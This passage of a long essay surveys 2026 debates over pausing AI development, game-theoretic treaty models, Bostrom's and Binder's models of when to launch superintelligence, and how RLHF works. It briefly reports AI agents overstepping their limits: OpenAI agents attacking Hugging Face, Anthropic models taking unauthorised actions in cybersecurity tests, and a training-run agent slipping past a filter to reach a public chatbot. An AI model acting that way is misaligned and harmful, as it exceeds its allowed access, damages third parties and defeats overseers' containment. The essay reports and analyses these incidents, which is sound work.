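In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence,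 careful work by every company would not be enough.

Amodei's point about authoritarian states also counts against a late slowdown. He accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because any more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. If safety needs more time than that, his plan needs China's agreement as well. The two sides then disagree mainly about when to negotiate and whether to keep building in the meantime. Treaties take years to negotiate, which favours starting talks early.

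People who prefer to wait also worry that an early pause could make a later one harder to achieve. If governments stop AI development while it still looks harmless, companies lose money and patients wait longer for new medicines. Voters who see nothing go wrong may conclude that the warnings were false, and politicians who lost support over the first pause would be reluctant to ask for another. Unused chips that piled up during the pause might also make progress jump when it ended.

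Supporters of an early treaty can answer that a first pause would leave behind useful things, such as inspectors, a register of chips and officials who know their counterparts abroad. They can add that early warnings don't seem to have used up people's patience. Nobody paused after the 2023 open letter, and Amodei still thinks a pause then would have made little sense, yet three years later he asked for a slowdown himself. But that is only evidence about warnings. No government has tried an early pause, so nobody knows how the public would react to one that seemed pointless.

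A government could also build the means to pause without using them yet. Anthropic moved towards this position in June 2026, when it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with a report published the day before, in which OpenAI insisted that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

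### What companies did in 2026

The first real pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason. By 7 August the company had determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level it classed as critical. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended, while staff did smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the model behaved as intended. It also monitored all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools.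 It estimated that this added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In July Anthropic disclosed three accidents of its own, in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It then suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only after their teams had met set security standards. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping.

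In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, so safety may not have been its only reason to consider slowing down.

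Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning. He had come a long way in a few months. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. Now he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
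2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

He said pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm its safety, rather than halting training.

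The response came the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve. By seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

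Critics said that agreeing with an essay commits a company to little. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought the essay would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic.

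Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected mainly that a slowdown would help a rival.

The Chinese government didn't welcome the essay either; its commerce ministry attacked it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Keeping chips from China lengthens the American lead, which gives democracies more time to slow down, but it also gives China a reason to distrust the agreement that he wants as the third step.

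OpenAI had to stop again eight days after Altman endorsed the essay. On 20 September an agent in a training run, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument for the run that this could not happen. It stopped the run and then suspended all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the July attack had not been enough.

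OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI described the new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Leading models now train with no live internet access, the company's strongest models constantly test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

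A large company can stop its most valuable work to fix a specific fault, and one has done so twice in two months. Both times, it stopped after something had gone wrong and restarted once it thought it had fixed the problem. The late-slowdown plan would be harder to carry out because a company would have to hold back a model that was working well, perhaps for a year, over dangers that had not yet appeared.

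### How much delay concern has bought

Christiano had earlier forecast that such concern would produce a delay of three to six months if the risks looked subtle, and one to two years in his median bad case.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. That is a little over a quarter of the low end of his forecast for subtle risks, though agents breaking into another company's computers is an obvious sign of danger. The 25-day total probably overstates the delay to the arrival date, because the August pause covered only one kind of training and researchers could carry on with other work. But the largest run was on hold for longer, Anthropic lost several weeks on some of its training, and extra monitoring will slow every future run a little.

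It is too early to say that Christiano was wrong. He forecast the total delay that concern would cause, and less than five months have passed since the July attack. If a law or an international agreement follows, the delay could still reach a year. But most of the delay he expected would have to come from decisions nobody has made yet.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law makes those decisions harder in the United States. It bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a deal to release better models more slowly could look like such an agreement. A company may slow down on its own, but then it alone bears the disadvantages.

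Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Anthropic had already asked for a lawful and verifiable way to pace the industry, Axios reported. Governments could exempt safety talks from competition law, but companies could also use the exemption to shelter talks about prices or market shares. A law that set the same limits for every company would largely avoid this problem, because each would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with its rivals.

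Amodei's second essay outlines such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also regulate the general rate of progress and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human researchers setting the pace. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for joint action by laboratories and government measures.

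Anyone who wants to save a slowdown for later still has to settle when to slow down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of thresholds based on how far AI exceeds human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold lies or what would count as passing. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the plan still doesn't identify the last safe point to stop.

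### An agreement with a clock

The AI Futures Project has worked out ways for governments to pace AI progress. One is the system of strict safety rules that the project thinks would roughly halve the risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company is creating, and the government would cap it. Under a more ambitious option, Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and large training runs would take place only in data centres the inspectors had audited.

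Plan A draws on both sides of the dispute, with an early treaty and a pause six years later. That gap would give inspectors time to practise before either country had much to gain by cheating.

Gan asks how long a pause of this kind could hold. If both countries stop, the gap in ability between them stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. In his model, computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats after two years has 16 times as much as it had at the start. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so its own research is about four times as fast. Copying does not speed up, so its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74.

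The time a cheating country needs to catch up matters because inspectors need time to discover the cheating and the other country needs time to respond. Suppose inspectors would find a secret project within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause. A year later, the cheating country needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so the discovery could come too late.

To find out when the agreement would break down, Gan gives each country's possible outcomes a value. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country starts work again and both end up racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, *q*, satisfies

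(1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 = 2.5,

which gives a *q* of about 32 percent. Inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect, in other words. But they must reach that 32 percent within the catch-up time, so as it shrinks they need to look harder, and each country will pay only so much for inspections.

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time | Detection rate needed, per month | Highest rate the countries would pay for |
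|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

After 18.9 months, inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost the countries more than the agreement is worth to them. If they also commit to equal safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, nearly twice as long as the longest of these.

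Gan made up the national values to illustrate the argument, so the exact months mean little. The fall in catch-up time is more reliable, at least while chips keep accumulating. If the treaty also froze the supply of chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares would like, the catch-up time would stop falling. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody was secretly making chips.

Gan also assumes that a country that cheats gains something important by overtaking the other for a while, even if it doesn't reach the most advanced AI first. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused front-runner, but the front-runner restarts and still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, this kind of cheating would not be worthwhile, and the agreement would be much easier to keep.

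The benefit of a joint pause depends even more on what happens afterwards. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent in the model. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29 percent if the front-runner pauses alone and to 27 percent if both countries pause, so a partner adds little in the first year. But a joint pause can continue beyond 12 months, when the rival would overtake a front-runner that paused alone. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent. All these results assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition safely, for instance because it can then defend the world against the other's AI. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country has finished too, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7.

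Diplomacy is still far from any of this. In the autumn of 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed this in his second essay, but a hotline provides no way to count chips or limit training. If Lifland and colleagues are right that the takeoff period will start in 2027, a treaty signed in 2029 would come about two years too late to govern its start.

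## What waiting costs, and models of the best date

A slowdown has drawbacks even if governments can arrange one. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might find cures for much of what kills them. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes also remain possible during a delay. Choosing when to launch superintelligence means weighing the safety that delay adds against these deaths and risks. The best date ranges from immediately to many decades from now across several models, partly because they differ in which people they count.

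### A rule for when to stop waiting

The simplest rule comes from McAleese's 2022 comparison: waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than another year without advanced AI adds. On his figures, waiting was clearly right. But safety research may get harder as the easy problems run out, while the dangers unrelated to AI continue, so waiting could eventually add more risk than it removes.

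Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worked out where that point lies. Let *b* be the yearly hazard from everything except AI, and let *p* be the chance that superintelligence launched at time *t* causes a catastrophe. Humanity comes through if it survives until the launch and the launch then goes well. The probability of both is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion *b* and raises the second. The best date comes when the chance of a successful launch is growing by exactly *b* a year, in proportional terms. If safety work reduces *p* at a steady rate *g*, that happens when

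p = b / (b + g).

If the other dangers carry a risk of 0.16 percentage points a year, Open Philanthropy's figure, and the risk from AI halves every twenty years, then *g* is about 0.035 and the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 4.4 percent. Starting from McAleese's 50 percent, that would take 70 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

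He was more worried about selfish developers. Someone who cares only about their own survival can also die of cancer or old age, so their *b* is much larger. With a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, they should launch at a risk of 42 percent under the same formula. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Based on the formula, one possible reason is that a selfish developer waiting for the risk to fall to 42 percent would launch earlier if a technique lowered it faster, but at the same risk.

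### Growing through the dangerous years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, gives a different reason to hurry. In Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", already able to build technologies that might destroy it but still too poor to spend much on preventing that. Faster growth may raise the danger in the short run, but it gets humanity through this period sooner.

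As societies get richer, they have reason to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. This is because a second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra year of life stays valuable however rich they are.

Suppose the time of perils would last 100 years, with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 18 percent. If growth is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total falls to 9.5 percent. If the faster growth also raises the yearly chance to 0.3 percent, the total is still only 14 percent. But if it raises the yearly chance to 0.4 percent, the total is about 18 percent, the same as with slower growth.

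We should expect that last case if the danger comes from inventing each new technology, because doubling the number of inventions per year then doubles the yearly risk. The argument works best for state risks, which build up over time. It also holds only if richer societies do spend money on safety, the spending works, and the hazard eventually falls close to zero. If some hazard remains forever, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast or slow progress is.

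The case for faster AI is weaker than the case for faster economic growth in general. Growth is supposed to reduce risk by making the world rich enough to pay for protection, but the world will not get much richer before superintelligence if it arrives within a few years. Speeding up AI alone would bring one dangerous step forward without first providing that wealth.

In a related 2024 model by Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. By Bostrom's account, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner tolerates far more risk, because living longer stays valuable even when extra consumption adds little.

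### Risky surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes this thought much further. It compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die before long without the operation. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, where the player risks death for no good reason.

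His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and half of all people are under about 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that rate the average life would last about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

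(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent. The result also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, and a reader of the forum version objected that the benefits might go only to billionaires. If one person in a hundred lived another 1,400 years and everyone else lived another 40, the average would be 53.6 years, and the highest risk worth taking would be about 25 percent.

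Bostrom says the calculation shows only that life expectancy would go up, and that he included it because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. He denies that the calculation makes a 97 percent risk "acceptable".

### How long the patient should wait

Few people face a choice between now and never. A patient can put off an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, and humanity can put off superintelligence while safety research continues. Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. If people die at a rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after it, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate *g*, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

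p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g).

This is nearly the same as Binder's formula, with the death rate of individuals in place of the hazard to humanity. In Bostrom's model *m₀* is 2.5 percent a year, about sixteen times the 0.16 percent in the earlier example.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
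| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for the last cell of the top row, but a reader recalculated it and found a misprint.)

Long waits are best when the danger starts high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves very quickly, a year or two is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little and people might as well launch while they are still alive. But in the model's most extreme case, with a 99 percent risk and no safety progress, it is best never to launch.

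The formula sets the level of risk at which to launch, and each year of safety work brings the world a year closer to that level. If the recommended wait is three years today, it will therefore be two years next year. The reader who found the misprint thought the model might instead postpone the launch forever, because next year's population will also have 40 years left to live and the recommended wait might be three years again.

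### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom then adds considerations to the basic model, some of which favor a longer wait and others a shorter one. Without them, if the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the centuries of extra life lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. The best wait then rises to 11.3 years. Discounting has a much larger effect when safety progress is slower. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

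Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Discounting can then shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

Finally, most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom accounts for this by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the last, at a rate taken from health economics. This raises the best wait again, to 8.4 years.

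At that point the risk of killing everyone would still be 20.6 percent. That risk is acceptable in the model because people would keep dying during a longer wait and the benefits would come later. The model isn't designed to find the date that minimises the risk of extinction.

### Why the best pause comes late

In the simpler version of the model, safety improves at a steady rate. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before AGI is ready to use from any deliberate pause between that point and its wide release. Researchers can only study weaker systems at first. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, correct its faults and use it to help with the research. He expects this to bring a burst of progress that fades as the easier problems run out.

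In one of his eight scenarios, AGI arrives in five years. The table follows a risk that would be 50 percent if AGI launched today.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is ready | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% |
| First burst of progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 20.6% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls very slowly |

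The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, exactly the length of the two fast stages. Another year would remove only about 1.5 percentage points of risk, too little to outweigh the deaths and discounting from waiting longer. Across the eight scenarios, the best pause is often a few months or a little over a year, though it reaches 6.3 years when risk is high and AGI is already available.

Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. In the five-year scenario, the best plan is then to build it immediately and pause for about four years. The launch comes more than two years earlier than it would if AGI arrived on schedule and the pause lasted 1.3 years. But by the figures in the table, the risk of extinction at launch would be 19.5 percent instead of 15.4, despite the much longer pause.

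Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is close to Altman's preference for an early start and a gradual finish. But the model assumes much of what it would need to show. In the scenario above, a month of work during the first burst reduces risk by the same proportion as eleven months of earlier work, while a month in the following year matches only 2.7 earlier months. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea. Someone who thinks the burst will be small, or that some problems need decades of theory, would get different advice.

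The model also assumes that a finished but unreleased system adds no danger of its own. In Gan's model it can, which is why late pauses can do harm there. Bostrom does test a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubles at that point, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 percent falls from 3 years to 1.3.

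Better medicine has the opposite effect. If ordinary death rates fell to the level he hopes superintelligence would achieve, the best pause in the 50 percent case would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.1. He thinks death rates are unlikely to fall that far quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. But even a reliable prospect of such a fall would make it sensible to wait longer.

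### Letting tests decide the date

Nobody will know the exact risk when AGI is ready. Bostrom therefore builds a version of his model in which the initial risk could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced it by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. These tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

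With tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, tests raise the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, they shorten the average pause by two years but raise the risk slightly. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

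### How a pause could backfire

All these models treat the launch date as something a planner can simply set. Real governments and companies would have to bring about a pause with laws, treaties or voluntary restraint, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which that could leave the world worse off. Some of them, such as a pause that comes too early or lets unused chips pile up, are familiar objections to slowing down. Others concern what a pause might do to politics:

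- An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.
- Badly designed rules could bury safety researchers in paperwork without reducing the real danger.
- The machinery needed to enforce a ban could move the world towards totalitarian government.
- A recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to one another.
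- A campaign for a pause could turn some of its supporters violent, or unite AI companies against safety researchers.
- A short pause could harden into a permanent ban, and nobody would ever get the benefits.

He gives no probabilities for these, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also accepts that a failed campaign could help, for example by bringing in more money for safety research.

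The dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company pausing while it is ahead, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up and needs no new enforcement agency. A government ban can last longer, but it brings more risk of military secrecy and bureaucracy. A worldwide ban with inspections could prevent some of that, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue, which makes a permanent ban more likely. He sees some promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

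He thinks the leading company is at most a few months ahead, which makes his preferred kind of pause harder than it was. That lead is long enough for the first burst of safety progress in his scenarios, but not for the year that follows.

### Only people now alive

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, a standpoint that philosophers call person-affecting. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of everyone who might have lived later doesn't make it any worse. He chose this standpoint and left how to minimise existential risk for later work. Readers were surprised, because his earlier writing had helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously.

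The reader who found the misprint in the forum version also tested how much this choice matters, using the basic model with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The reader assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, which would reduce it from 1,120 more years to 1,008. The table also shows the result of Binder's formula for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, again assuming a 0.16 percent annual risk from other dangers.

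| What the planner wants | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The longest lives for people now alive | 8 months | 18.6% |
| The same, minus a tenth given up for future generations | 11 years | 6.3% |
| The best chance that humanity survives | 25 years | 1.5% |

A small concession to future people therefore removes about two thirds of the risk. In the reader's calculations, that concession delays every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, and many by ten to twenty. Giving up half of life expectancy delays every launch by at least 28 years.

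The same reader gave a starker example of what the model leaves out. In the first calculation, a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The second launch would horrify most people, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal results in themselves. Both replies are sensible, but they rely on moral ideas that his models do not include.

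### What living people want

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend life but calls the push to hurry abhorrent. He thinks most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves, and he expects that few would accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that the paper he criticizes leaves out consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step.

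Jan Kulveit, a researcher who replied to the forum version, similarly argued that a model of living people's interests should include their wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. The paper discusses concern for relatives, but Bostrom thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. These concerns can offset each other only among people who are already alive.

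Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He compared the question of who should decide to surgery, where the patient makes the final choice but still benefits from knowing the odds. He added that voters and governments already act more as if they cared about living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist.

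Some evidence supports this last claim. One of his defenders cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. A critic answered that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive went on to lead happy lives. Both can be right, since people may give future generations some weight but much less than they give themselves. The reader's calculation suggests that even a modest weight changes the date by years.

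Bostrom wrote in the paper that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom called this kind of caveat a "deniability clause" and feared that politicians or AI executives would treat the paper as advice. One critic in the forum discussion pointed out that the paper's conclusion states the comparison with surgery without any "if", and thought that almost no reader would realise how much depends on the moral assumption.

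Several critics also thought Bostrom had ignored better ways to save the living. Research on ageing might succeed without superintelligence, and freezing people after death might allow later doctors to revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that freezing already works well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. The paper tests what happens if death rates fall but doesn't estimate how likely that is. That omission matters because, by Bostrom's own account, a breakthrough could justify waiting for decades.

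The models also leave out fates worse than death. One reader feared that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else forever. If such outcomes are likely, the worst result is below zero on Bostrom's scale, and all the waiting times he calculates are too short.

Among people now alive, the old and sick gain most from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Poor people also have more reason to favor an early launch, because they have less to lose and, on average, fewer years left. Bostrom concludes that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier than his main models suggest.

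### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

Utilitarians judge an action by its effect on total welfare, and some common reasons for delay do not fit that standard. One is Haggstrom's demand for consent, since a utilitarian would override a majority if the expected benefits were large enough.

In an argument under the forum version, a supporter of faster AI said that a government that blocked medical progress would be harming the patients who died as a result. An opponent replied that the patients would only miss a benefit, and that failing to help is different from causing harm. Many people find that distinction convincing, but utilitarians don't, because the same number of people die either way.

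Utilitarians can still make a strong case for delay by counting future people. If extinction would prevent more than 10²³ good lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a long delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued along these lines. The supporter complained that with so many possible future people, the eight billion alive today hardly count. He called this a "ghastly moral stance", and admitted that his own case for speed depended largely on the risk being low.

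That case also depends on the assumption that a future without humans would contain little of value. But a strict utilitarian cares about welfare wherever it occurs. If the AI systems that displaced humanity had rich and happy lives, a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed but might barely reduce the value of the far future. Delay would then preserve far less value than in the usual argument, and sick people would still die during the wait.

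Supporters of delay can answer that an AI with badly chosen goals might feel nothing, or might fill the future with suffering. That argument is still utilitarian, but it rests on a guess about minds that do not exist yet. They can also say that humanity's survival matters for its own sake, whatever replaces it. This reason is respectable but not utilitarian, and probably most people who want to slow AI down believe something like it.

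## RLHF: what it did to the speed of AI

Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF to make AI safer, and it helped make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing products in history. Some people who worry about AI have criticised the work for that reason. Christiano and one of his critics have both estimated how much ChatGPT sped up AI, so we can use the case to test the break-even rule.

### How RLHF works

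A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. This teaches it a great deal but doesn't make it do what people ask. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing assignments, while a model of the same size trained with RLHF wrote the story.

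Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI got this result in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 requests.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from rankings for about 33,000 requests to predict which answers people would prefer.
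3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 more requests. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons at once. For each pair, the reward model's error, or loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here *x* is the request, *y₁* is the answer the contractor preferred, *y₂* is the other answer, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives an answer. (This *r* is unrelated to the value of late preparation time.) The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the prediction is 27 percent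 and the loss is 1.31. Training minimizes the average loss. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

In the third step, the language model tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives an answer and *π₀* is the probability it gave before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and *β* sets its strength. In theory, the best compromise multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose two answers were equally likely at first, and one scores a point higher. If *β* is 0.5, it becomes about 7 times as likely as the other. If *β* is 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

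The penalty is necessary because the reward model is a rough copy of human judgement. It learned from ordinary answers, so its scores become unreliable for very strange ones. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues explained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a model rewarded only for positive-sounding text would end up writing incoherently.

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original kind of training into the third step.

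Fine-tuning the largest model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train the original GPT-3. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had been training machines with human ratings since at least 2009, but on much simpler tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which was hard to capture in a scoring formula. Christiano had considered using computer-generated feedback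 instead, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real people would make the result more convincing.

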